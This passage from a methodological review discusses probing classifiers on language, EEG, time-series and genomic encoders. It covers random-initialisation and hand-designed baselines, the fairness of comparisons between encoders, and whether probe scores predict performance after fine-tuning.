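Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, argue that a word's vector might contain the neighbouring words in compressed form, and that a probe might learn a grammatical task from those. They therefore object to treating high accuracy on the task as evidence that the encoder has computed the grammatical structure. Researchers have drawn that inference because the probe receives only one word's vector at a time.

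To test whether the representations encode neighbouring words, they trained probes with one hidden layer of 64 units to identify the word up to three places before or after the current one. The probes had 43,124 training examples and 8,282 words to choose from. The table gives the best accuracy of any layer, in percent, with ELMo's context-free word vectors for comparison.

| Word to predict | ELMo's word vectors | ELMo, best layer | BERT, best layer |
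|---|---|---|---|
| Previous | 11.3 | 43.9 | 51.2 |
| Next | 12.1 | 43.7 | 62.3 |
| Two places away | 7.6 | 21.5 | 24.2 |
| Three places away | 5.6 | 12.8 | 14.7 |

These figures probably understate how much a probe can use, because a near miss, such as another form of the same verb, counts as an error.

Kunz and Kuhlmann then state a *context-only hypothesis*, that the probe uses only the identity of the neighbouring words. They ask researchers who claim to have found grammatical structure to reject this hypothesis, and argue that none of the usual baselines allows them to. Random word vectors and control tasks only test how well a probe memorises. Trained word vectors without context contain no information about the neighbours, so the hypothesis predicts that contextual representations will beat them. An untrained network on top of word vectors is a stronger baseline because it also mixes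 in the neighbours. But a trained network might beat it by compressing information about the neighbours better or by retaining more useful neighbours, without representing any grammar. To rule this out, a researcher would have to know every other difference between the two networks, and so understand the trained one fully.

Zhang and Bowman's results limit the hypothesis but do not refute it. Their trained encoders tagged better than the untrained network, even though the untrained network preserved more of the neighbouring words. The trained encoders' advantage therefore cannot come from storing more exact neighbours, but it could still come from an approximate record that groups similar words together.

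The hypothesis also suggests another explanation for layer rankings, which is that each task might do best on the layer that retains the words it needs. Earlier studies had found that BERT's lower layers do best on local tasks such as tagging and its middle layers on relations between words, much like the stages of a traditional language-processing program. In Kunz and Kuhlmann's experiment, adjacent words were easiest to recover from layers 2 and 3, while layers 5 and 6 were best for recovering words two or three places away.

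Weakening the probe by giving it fewer labelled examples did not settle how to rank representations. If layer 6 of BERT encoded grammatical relations directly, its lead over the input word vectors should grow as examples become scarce. Instead, the word vectors did better with up to 1,024 examples for naming a relation, and with up to 512 for deciding whether two words are related. Zhang and Bowman's trained encoder had done relatively better with fewer examples, but they compared it with an untrained network, whereas BERT's input vectors are trained. Kunz and Kuhlmann suspect that common words like "the" are easier to memorise from the input vectors, and that this lets a probe learn the simplest relations quickly.

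They recommend treating vectors as collections of features that make a task easier or harder to learn. This is enough for someone who only wants to label sentences, since neighbouring words are as good a source of labels as grammar.

### Encoders retain properties that their training did not require

Researchers also use probes to infer what a model relies on. If a probe can predict tense from the vectors of a model trained on natural language inference, they may conclude that the model uses tense to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this inference by making tense useless for that judgment.

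They took a large inference dataset and kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Tense never varies in these pairs, so it cannot help a model choose an answer. For comparison, they trained the same encoders on equally many pairs sampled from the full dataset. They did the same for pairs with only singular subjects and pairs with only singular objects. The probes' training and test sets shared none of the words tied to the property, so a probe could not score well simply by memorising those words. The table gives probe accuracy for a recurrent encoder that averages its states over the sentence, where guessing would score 50.

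| Property | Trained word vectors: varied | Trained word vectors: constant | Random starting vectors: varied | Random starting vectors: constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

With trained word vectors, keeping the property constant lowered probe accuracy by at most 2.6 points for any of the four encoders. Starting from random word vectors instead lowered it by 10 to 20 points for the encoder in the table. The trained word vectors therefore accounted for more than half of the accuracy above chance for tense, and for between a third and a half for the other two properties. The remaining 13 to 19 points above chance do not depend on whether the property was useful. Probing an untrained encoder would show how much of that remainder comes from random layers.

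Ravichander and colleagues used an artificial task to test probes on a property that could not have helped the encoder. The encoder had to decide whether two strings of the letters "a" and "b" began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a "c" into a random half of the strings. Probes still detected the "c" well above chance. They were less accurate when the encoder's vectors were narrower, although the encoder did its own task equally well at every width from 10 to 600. A wider encoder can therefore score higher in a probing comparison on a property that is irrelevant to its task.

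Probes are still informative about vectors that someone plans to reuse for another purpose. Ravichander and colleagues note that how the information got into the vectors does not matter for that use.

To learn what a model relies on, researchers can change its vectors and observe the effect on its output. They must still choose a function family, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They studied a method that matches parts of a network's vectors to the steps of a proposed algorithm. The researcher replaces one part with its value from another input and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Most studies use linear functions to find the matching parts. Sutter and colleagues proved that with unrestricted functions, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm.

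In the paper's experiments, language models with random weights matched, with 100 percent accuracy, an algorithm that works out which of two named people receives something. On another task, earlier work with linear functions had found the first layer easier to match than later ones, but this difference disappeared with more powerful functions. Random networks did need more complex functions than trained ones for a perfect match, and the functions needed became simpler as training progressed.

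### What a comparison can still claim

Defenders of probing can grant much of this and still compare encoders, because a comparison needs less evidence than the claims that these arguments undermine. With a linear probe and 1,000 labelled sentences, tags can be easier to predict from encoder A's vectors than from B's even if both encoders contain the same information, the probe learns from neighbouring words and neither model uses the tags. Whitney and colleagues define quality this way, with the best representation being the one that allows the most efficient learning of a predictor for the task.

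| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The label is easier to predict from A than from B, with this probe and this many examples | A gap larger than the noise, from a set-up that favours neither encoder |
| Training made the label easier to predict from A | The same probe on random or partly trained versions of A |
| A represents grammar and not only nearby words | A baseline with equally usable nearby words, which Kunz and Kuhlmann doubt anyone can identify yet |
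| A relies on the property | Changes to A's vectors that alter its output as predicted, using a restricted family of functions |

Even the first claim is sensitive to details such as vector length. Kunz and Kuhlmann compared ELMo's word vectors, which have 512 entries, with its first layer, which has 1,024. The first layer led at every training size. They then doubled the length of the word vectors by joining each one to a copy of itself, which adds no information. The doubled vectors beat the first layer with up to 2,048 training examples. With all the data, doubling made almost no difference (72.9 percent against 72.7), and the first layer was far ahead at 85.7.

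Fixing the probe and the number of examples makes the comparison well defined, but it does not widen the gap between encoders on a saturated task, and the resulting ranking holds only for that set-up. For naming grammatical relations, a user should prefer BERT's input vectors with 500 labelled examples but layer 6 with 4,000. A researcher can rank one encoder above another without specifying the number of examples only if the first performs better at every number that users might have.

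## Two disputes: which random baseline is right, and whether probe rankings predict use

A random network can match a trained one either because almost any features solve the task or because the input already contains the answer in a form that random layers pass on. In the first case, we learn little about encoders. In the second, the task may still be difficult and worth solving, and a trained encoder that does no better than a random one has missed something useful. Features that specialists compute directly from the input help to tell the two cases apart, and recent studies of brain recordings provide good examples.

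### Brain recordings and time series

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Zare (2026), in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, tested five pretrained EEG encoders on 1,187 recordings from a hospital in Seoul. The probes classified recordings as normal cognition, mild cognitive impairment or dementia. Scores are AUROC values, which measure the chance that a probe ranks a random member of a class above a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. The best probe on each encoder scored between 0.527 and 0.677. The same kinds of probe reached 0.734 on 173 hand-designed features, mainly the share of the signal's power in each frequency band and simple measures of the signal's shape.

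Zare also gave REVE, the largest of the five encoders, random weights. Three random copies averaged 0.667 on this task, compared with 0.570 for the pretrained encoder. Pretrained encoders did badly on the task, so it cannot be so easy that any encoder does well. More likely, the diagnosis affects the signal's frequency content, random layers preserve much of that content, and pretraining either discarded it or stored it in a form the probe could not use.

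On other tasks, pretraining helped a great deal or made no difference:

| Task | Encoder | Hand-designed features | Random weights | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stages of dementia | REVE | 0.734 | 0.667 | 0.570 |
| Epileptic seizures | REVE | 0.715 | 0.691 | 0.793 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia | REVE | 0.671 | 0.574 | 0.767 |
| Alzheimer's or healthy | BIOT | 0.835 | 0.835 | 0.836 |

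On the third task, REVE scores 19 points higher than its random copies, but about half of that gain only brings it level with the hand-designed features. On the seizure task, a random linear projection of the raw signal scored 0.505, while the random network scored 0.691. The random network's score therefore depended on its nonlinear architecture, not just on having many random features.

Zare credits an encoder with a real advantage only if it beats the strongest hand-designed features, the confidence interval for its lead excludes zero, its pretraining data does not overlap with the test data, and it beats both random weights and shuffled labels. No encoder met all four conditions on any of the six tasks. REVE led hand-designed features by 9.6 points on the third task, but with 59 participants the interval ran from −3.2 to 23.4. Zare drew up the conditions after seeing the results, so they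 are more a proposal for later studies than a test that these encoders failed.

The result on dementia stages also has a weakness, because Zare reduced REVE's vectors from 38,912 entries to their first 50 principal components, the directions in which they vary most. The other encoders' vectors had 200 or 256 entries and were not reduced. Kutluozen and colleagues' experiments on reverse predictivity showed that a label can be easy to predict from a trained encoder's vectors and still account for little of their variance. The reduction may therefore have removed more information about the diagnosis from the pretrained vectors than from the random ones. Repeating the comparison with more components would test this.

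*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) compared six EEG encoders, including one developed by Jeon, Cho and Suh, with random copies and with a probe on the signal's power in five frequency bands. The random copy matched or beat the pretrained version for three of the six encoders on sleep stages and for three of the six on emotions. On emotions, the frequency features beat every pretrained encoder. On sleep stages, five pretrained encoders beat the frequency features, but the random copies of three of those five scored even higher. An encoder can therefore beat hand-designed features even if training contributed nothing to its lead.

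Using fewer labels revealed an advantage for pretraining in Zhang and Bowman's language models, but not in the encoders Jeon and colleagues tested. When Jeon and colleagues cut the training labels to 10 percent, the gap between pretrained and random encoders grew by more than 0.02 in only 5 of 18 comparisons, and the pretrained encoder was ahead in only 2 of those 5.

Pretraining did somewhat better in a study of other time series, such as sensor readings. In *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models*, Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim (2026) compared seven pretrained models with five randomly initialized copies of each on up to 27 datasets. The pretrained models scored 2.6 percentage points higher on average and did better in 127 of 183 comparisons. Only one model's gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, though Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim warn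 that this does not make the others equivalent to random networks.

They also tested ROCKET, a time-series classifier built on random convolutional filters. On the 24 datasets that all methods completed, ROCKET averaged 75.4 percent and the best pretrained model averaged 73.1. The comparison slightly favours ROCKET because each pretrained model's score is an average over four classifiers, some of which may suit it badly. Even so, it shows that a pretrained architecture with random weights can give much worse features than the best random method available.

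### What each baseline keeps

Researchers who disagree about random baselines often want to measure different things. Each baseline keeps some sources of information and removes others, so a gain over the baseline measures only the effect of what that baseline removes.

| Baseline | What it keeps | What a gain over it shows |
|---|---|---|
| A random vector for each word | Which word it is | The encoder adds similarity between words, context, or both |
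| A fully random network | Word identity and the architecture, including how it mixes neighbouring words | Training made the label easier to predict |
| Trained word vectors under random layers | All of the above, plus similarity between words | Training the upper layers helped |
| Shuffled trained weights | The architecture and the sizes of the trained weights | The arrangement of the weights matters |
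| A small trained model | Whatever a modest model extracts from the same input | The larger model makes the label easier to predict, for whatever reason |
| Hand-designed input features | What specialists already know how to compute | The encoder offers something beyond those features |

Using two baselines can split a probe's score into parts. In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained the same kind of linear classifier on random word vectors, GloVe's trained word vectors and RoBERTa's representations. GloVe's lead over random vectors shows how much similarity between words helps, and most of RoBERTa's further lead over GloVe should come from context.

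Hand-designed baselines for text are usually classifiers that count words. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* requires a probe to beat such a classifier by at least 10 percentage points on the paper's compositional moral pairs. A fixed threshold is easy to apply, but it doesn't account for the size of the test set. That study used 80 test sentences, so chance alone could produce much of a 10-point lead.

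### Word vectors that adapt to the task

The choice of random baseline can change a study's conclusion. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, asked whether language models learn to identify who did what to whom without being taught to. They trained four small transformers on Wikipedia text, then gave them a sentence and a question such as "Who took a walk?" A linear output layer marked the answer in the sentence. They used F1 to measure the overlap between the marked words and the correct ones.

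In the main experiment, Griffiths and Musolesi froze the transformer layers but trained the word vectors and the output layer on the task. They trained the word vectors because the input included a separator that had never been used in that role during the models' training. The random baseline had random layers, and its word vectors were trained in the same way. In a stricter version, they trained only the separator's vector and the output layer.

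| Parameters in the layers | Adaptable vectors: random layers | Adaptable vectors: pretrained layers | Frozen vectors: random model | Frozen vectors: pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2 | 36.4 | 24.4 | 23.9 |
| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 27.4 | 27.9 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 27.8 | 30.5 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 28.0 | 31.6 |

With adaptable word vectors, pretraining appears to contribute 12 to 19 points. With frozen ones, it contributes between −0.5 and 3.6 points, and the gain is statistically significant only for the two larger models. Griffiths and Musolesi conclude that the gain of 12 to 19 points comes from both what the layers had learned in pretraining and the adaptation of the word vectors.

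However, adaptation alone cannot explain the larger gain. The pretrained models scored 12 to 13 points higher with adaptable word vectors than with frozen ones, while the random layers had the same adaptable vectors and did not benefit from them. The pretrained layers must therefore do something useful with the adapted vectors. But an experiment that changes the word vectors no longer probes a fixed representation and is closer to light fine-tuning, in which training on a new task changes the model's own weights.

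The largest model has a larger raw gain than the smallest, but a smaller normalised gain (0.47 compared with 0.60) when full fine-tuning is the ceiling. Full fine-tuning helps the largest model much more, so its ceiling is 65.8, compared with 44.6 for the smallest.

### Shuffled weights and small trained models

New random weights may differ from trained ones in size as well as in arrangement, and a difference in size can have large effects in a deep network. *C3P* (2026), a study of bacterial gene regulation, compared several genomic language models, including Evo2, with random copies. The random copy of Evo2 produced invalid numbers until the researchers drew its weights from a narrow normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.005. "Random initialisation" can therefore mean different baselines for different models.

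Shuffling the trained weights avoids having to choose the sizes of random weights. In an informal experiment on LLaMA-2-13B, a 2023 language model, a researcher shuffled every weight matrix along its last dimension. If a shuffle rearranges every word's vector in the same way, it preserves the distances between words exactly, so the baseline keeps the similarities learned in training. Rearranging each vector differently largely removes those similarities.

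The experiment also showed that any baseline can fall below chance, which exaggerates the trained network's gain. Probes had to tell true statements about cities from false ones, and some scored below 50 percent on new statements. They had 2,400 training examples with 5,120 entries each, so they could fit almost any labelling. Suppose five true and five false statements mention India, and the training set contains all five true ones but only three of the false ones. A probe may learn that statements about India tend to be true, and then get the two false statements in the test set wrong. Keeping all statements about a country on the same side of the split would remove this source of error.

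A small trained model is a harder baseline to beat because it already encodes much of the input's meaning. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, used one to study Llama 3.3 70B. Given 100 mildly problematic writing requests, Llama answered some and responded to 42 with a clarifying question. A probe on Llama's vectors, recorded just before it began to respond, predicted which it would do with a balanced accuracy of 0.866 at the best layer. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing gives 0.5.

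The same probe reached 0.72 on a 1-billion-parameter model that had not produced any of the responses. Requests that draw a clarifying question tend to be ambiguous, and a small model can represent that ambiguity too. The larger model's lead of about 15 points is roughly 2.6 standard errors, treating the two scores as independent. The lead may reflect what the larger model was about to do, but Jalal-Kamali cautions that it may partly come from representing the same request in more detail. The larger model's vectors also have more dimensions. A model of similar size that rarely asks for clarification would be a closer control.

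Jalal-Kamali obtained stronger evidence by removing one direction from the vectors. This cut the number of clarifying questions from 21 to 9 on one set of 50 requests and from 23 to 5 on the other. Removing a random direction lowered the first count only to 19 and left the second at 23. These results are evidence that the model uses the first direction, which no baseline could have shown.

### Matching width, penalty and layer

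A random copy of an encoder has the same width as the original. Small models and hand-designed features usually don't, so part of the encoder's gain over them may come from width alone. Adding random features to the narrower input, or reducing both inputs to the same number of dimensions, would test this. But random features add noise, and a reduction can discard information about the label, as it may have done with REVE.

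Using the same penalty for two encoders can be unfair even when their features have equal width. Tuning the penalty doubled the score of Kutluozen and colleagues' random DINOv3 but barely changed the trained one's. *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (2026) shows that the best penalty can vary widely even for one encoder. It tuned logistic-regression probes on vectors from BIOT, choosing among seven penalty strengths that spanned a factor of a million. Of 120 choices, 39 fell on the strongest penalty, 35 on a common default and 6 on the weakest. Since the strongest penalty was chosen so often, an even stronger one might sometimes have been better.

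Researchers should therefore tune the penalty separately for the trained encoder and each baseline, using the same options and validation procedure. Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim did this. Jeon and colleagues used the common default throughout, so tuning might change some of their comparisons in either direction. Zare also used fixed settings, but changing the penalty a hundredfold did not change the seizure result.

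If a researcher picks the layer with the best test score and reports that score, it is too high because the layer was chosen partly by chance. Jeon and colleagues found that choosing the layer on validation data instead lowered the reported score by 0.034 on average and by as much as 0.191. In 9 of 36 cases, the apparent advantage of an intermediate layer over the last one disappeared.

Even with matched probes, a single random copy is an imprecise baseline. In Jeon and colleagues' study, two random copies of the same EEG encoder differed by 0.030 on average and by 0.115 in one case. Many reported gains are smaller than that.

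### How to tell an empty task from an informative input

A decisive experiment would remove the suspected information from the input, for example by filtering out the frequency bands that predict dementia, and repeat the probing. If the random network's score then fell to chance, its success had depended on that information. If a pretrained encoder still scored well while the random network did not, the encoder had captured other predictive information, and the original task had failed to reveal a real difference between the two. If the random network's score did not fall, it was using information that the hand-designed features had not captured.

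A programming error in Jeon and colleagues' own encoder led to something similar. Its first layer removed almost everything above 1 hertz, leaving 0.6 percent of the signal's power in the bands from 8 to 30 hertz, compared with 14 percent in the input. The encoder ranked last of the six pretrained encoders on the three tasks that specialists usually solve with frequency features, and first on four tasks about imagined movements and responses to events. This fits the idea that much of the information needed for the first three tasks is already in the input, but the encoder also differed from the others in architecture and training.

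The experiment would also need a ceiling, the highest score that the labels allow. If random vectors for each word reach that ceiling, the task tests nothing beyond memorising words. If hand-designed features, random networks and pretrained encoders all score 0.7 but a specialised model scores 0.9, the task is informative and the pretrained encoders are weak. None of the studies above tests all of these baselines and a ceiling on the same task.

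### Do probe scores predict performance after fine-tuning?

Most people use probe scores to predict which encoder will do best after fine-tuning, or on data unlike its training data. The evidence that probes can predict this is strong in some settings and poor in others.

*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) measured how linearly language models represent 17 relations and how well they generalised on each relation after fine-tuning. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.83 to 0.94 in eight models. This is good evidence that linear structure is useful, but each correlation compares relations within a single model. A person choosing between models would need a correlation across models for the same relation.

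When Jeon and colleagues compared encoders, the ranking on one task, about imagined movements, reversed completely after fine-tuning. Their own encoder had the highest probe score, 0.709, and the next highest was 0.570. After fine-tuning, theirs scored 0.515, close to guessing, while another encoder, CBraMod, reached 0.848. The case is unusual because of the programming error and because they had used this dataset while developing their encoder. It still shows that the encoder with the highest probe score can be almost useless after fine-tuning.

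Probe rankings predicted final results much better in a medical imaging study. In *When Do Cheap Probes Predict Expensive Training?*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared nine versions of six encoders for three-dimensional CT scans. Language models use the encoders' output to write reports and answer questions about the scans. For each version, they trained a small probe in minutes and separately fine-tuned a whole language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the encoder's output. The rank correlation between probe scores and final results was 0.90 for diseases in the written reports, 0.93 for questions about size, density and texture, and 0.97 for questions about location. Choosing the encoder with the best probe score gave 95 to 100 percent of the best final result.

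Several features of the experiment favoured the probe. It received the same output that the language model did, and it predicted the measurements from which Liang and colleagues had built the questions. It was also nonlinear, because it learned which parts of a scan to attend to. Jeon and colleagues used full fine-tuning, which changes the encoder, so their result also depends on how well the encoder trains. A probe on the encoder's original vectors cannot measure that.

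The encoders' final scores for diseases also ranged widely, from 0.31 to 0.49, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. The top three were within 0.003 of each other, and a correlation weighted toward the top of the ranking was lower, at 0.73. The rank correlation was only about 0.6 for two measures of word overlap with the reference reports, on which all nine versions scored nearly the same. Final results can therefore be saturated too, and no probe can predict an order that would change if the fine-tuning were repeated.

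Liang and colleagues cite earlier findings that probe scores correlate with fine-tuning results for images and text. They add that the correlation is weaker for self-supervised encoders, which learn without labels, and for tasks unlike the training data. Both conditions are common for the encoders people now probe.

A probe ranking on one task may not even predict the ranking on another. In *GENEB*, Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov (2026) probed 40 genomic models on 100 tasks in 13 categories. Enformer ranked only moderately overall but was best in three categories, including the binding of proteins that regulate genes. Someone who chose a model for one of those categories by overall rank would miss the best one.

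### Raw accuracy, gain and harder tasks as predictors

None of these studies tests whether gain over a random network, or accuracy on a harder probing task, predicts final performance better than raw accuracy. Encoders with the same random baseline rank the same by gain as by raw accuracy, so gain can only predict better when the encoders being compared have different architectures.

Ranking models by their gain over random copies can lead to a very different choice than ranking them by accuracy. Among Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim's seven time-series models, NuTime had the largest gain, 5.2 percentage points, but ranked sixth in accuracy on the 24 common datasets. It would be a poor choice for someone who wants to classify time series from frozen vectors. Gain might still be informative for someone who plans to fine-tune, if a large gain means that the model learned structure in pretraining that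 further training can build on.

Jeon and colleagues' results contain one case for this idea and one against it. Their own encoder's winning probe score on imagined movements came from an early layer, and the random copy produced much the same pattern across layers. Gain over random would have given a reason not to choose it that raw accuracy did not. On recordings of Alzheimer's patients, the probe showed a gain for another encoder, LUNA, of 0.011 in one run and 0.104 in another. But after fine-tuning, the pretrained LUNA scored 0.290 lower than its random copy.

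These two cases come from a comparison of 30 encoder-dataset pairs. Only six differences between pretrained and random encoders after fine-tuning, five positive and one negative, were more than twice their standard deviation between seeds. The other 24 are hard to distinguish from noise, so those pairs cannot settle whether probe rankings predict performance after fine-tuning.

The evidence for harder tasks is also indirect. Liu and colleagues probed 62 checkpoints of RoBERTa as it trained. On grammatical tasks, 97 percent of the improvement came within the first fifth of training, while most tests of factual and commonsense knowledge needed more than half of the training. Among applications, performance on sentiment and simple question answering levelled off early, but performance on more demanding reading tasks kept improving. Anyone using a grammatical probe to decide when to stop training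 would therefore have stopped too soon for those reading tasks. However, Liu and colleagues compared the shapes of the curves and did not correlate scores across encoders, and their harder tests used the model's own word predictions instead of a trained probe.

A direct test would fine-tune many encoders with different architectures on the same tasks, with several seeds and a learning rate tuned for each encoder. It would then correlate the results with three predictors: raw accuracy on an easy probing task, gain over several random copies, and raw accuracy on a harder task. The number of encoders matters. The usual approximate 95 percent interval for a correlation r across n encoders is

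tanh(artanh r ± 1.96/√(n − 3)).

With nine encoders and a correlation of 0.90, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.59 to 0.98. Distinguishing a predictor with a correlation of 0.9 from one with 0.8, at 80 percent power, would take about 115 encoders per predictor if each predictor were tested on a separate set. Testing all predictors on the same encoders would usually take fewer. A collection like the 40 genomic models in *GENEB* would be a reasonable start if someone added randomly initialized copies and fine-tuning results.

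A clearly higher correlation for gain would support subtracting the random baseline when choosing an encoder, not only when studying what training does. A higher correlation for the harder task would support replacing saturated tasks. If raw accuracy on the easy task had an equally high correlation, practitioners could ignore saturation as long as the encoders differed enough. The sceptics' case would be strongest if all three correlations were close to zero among the better encoders, because users have to choose between those.
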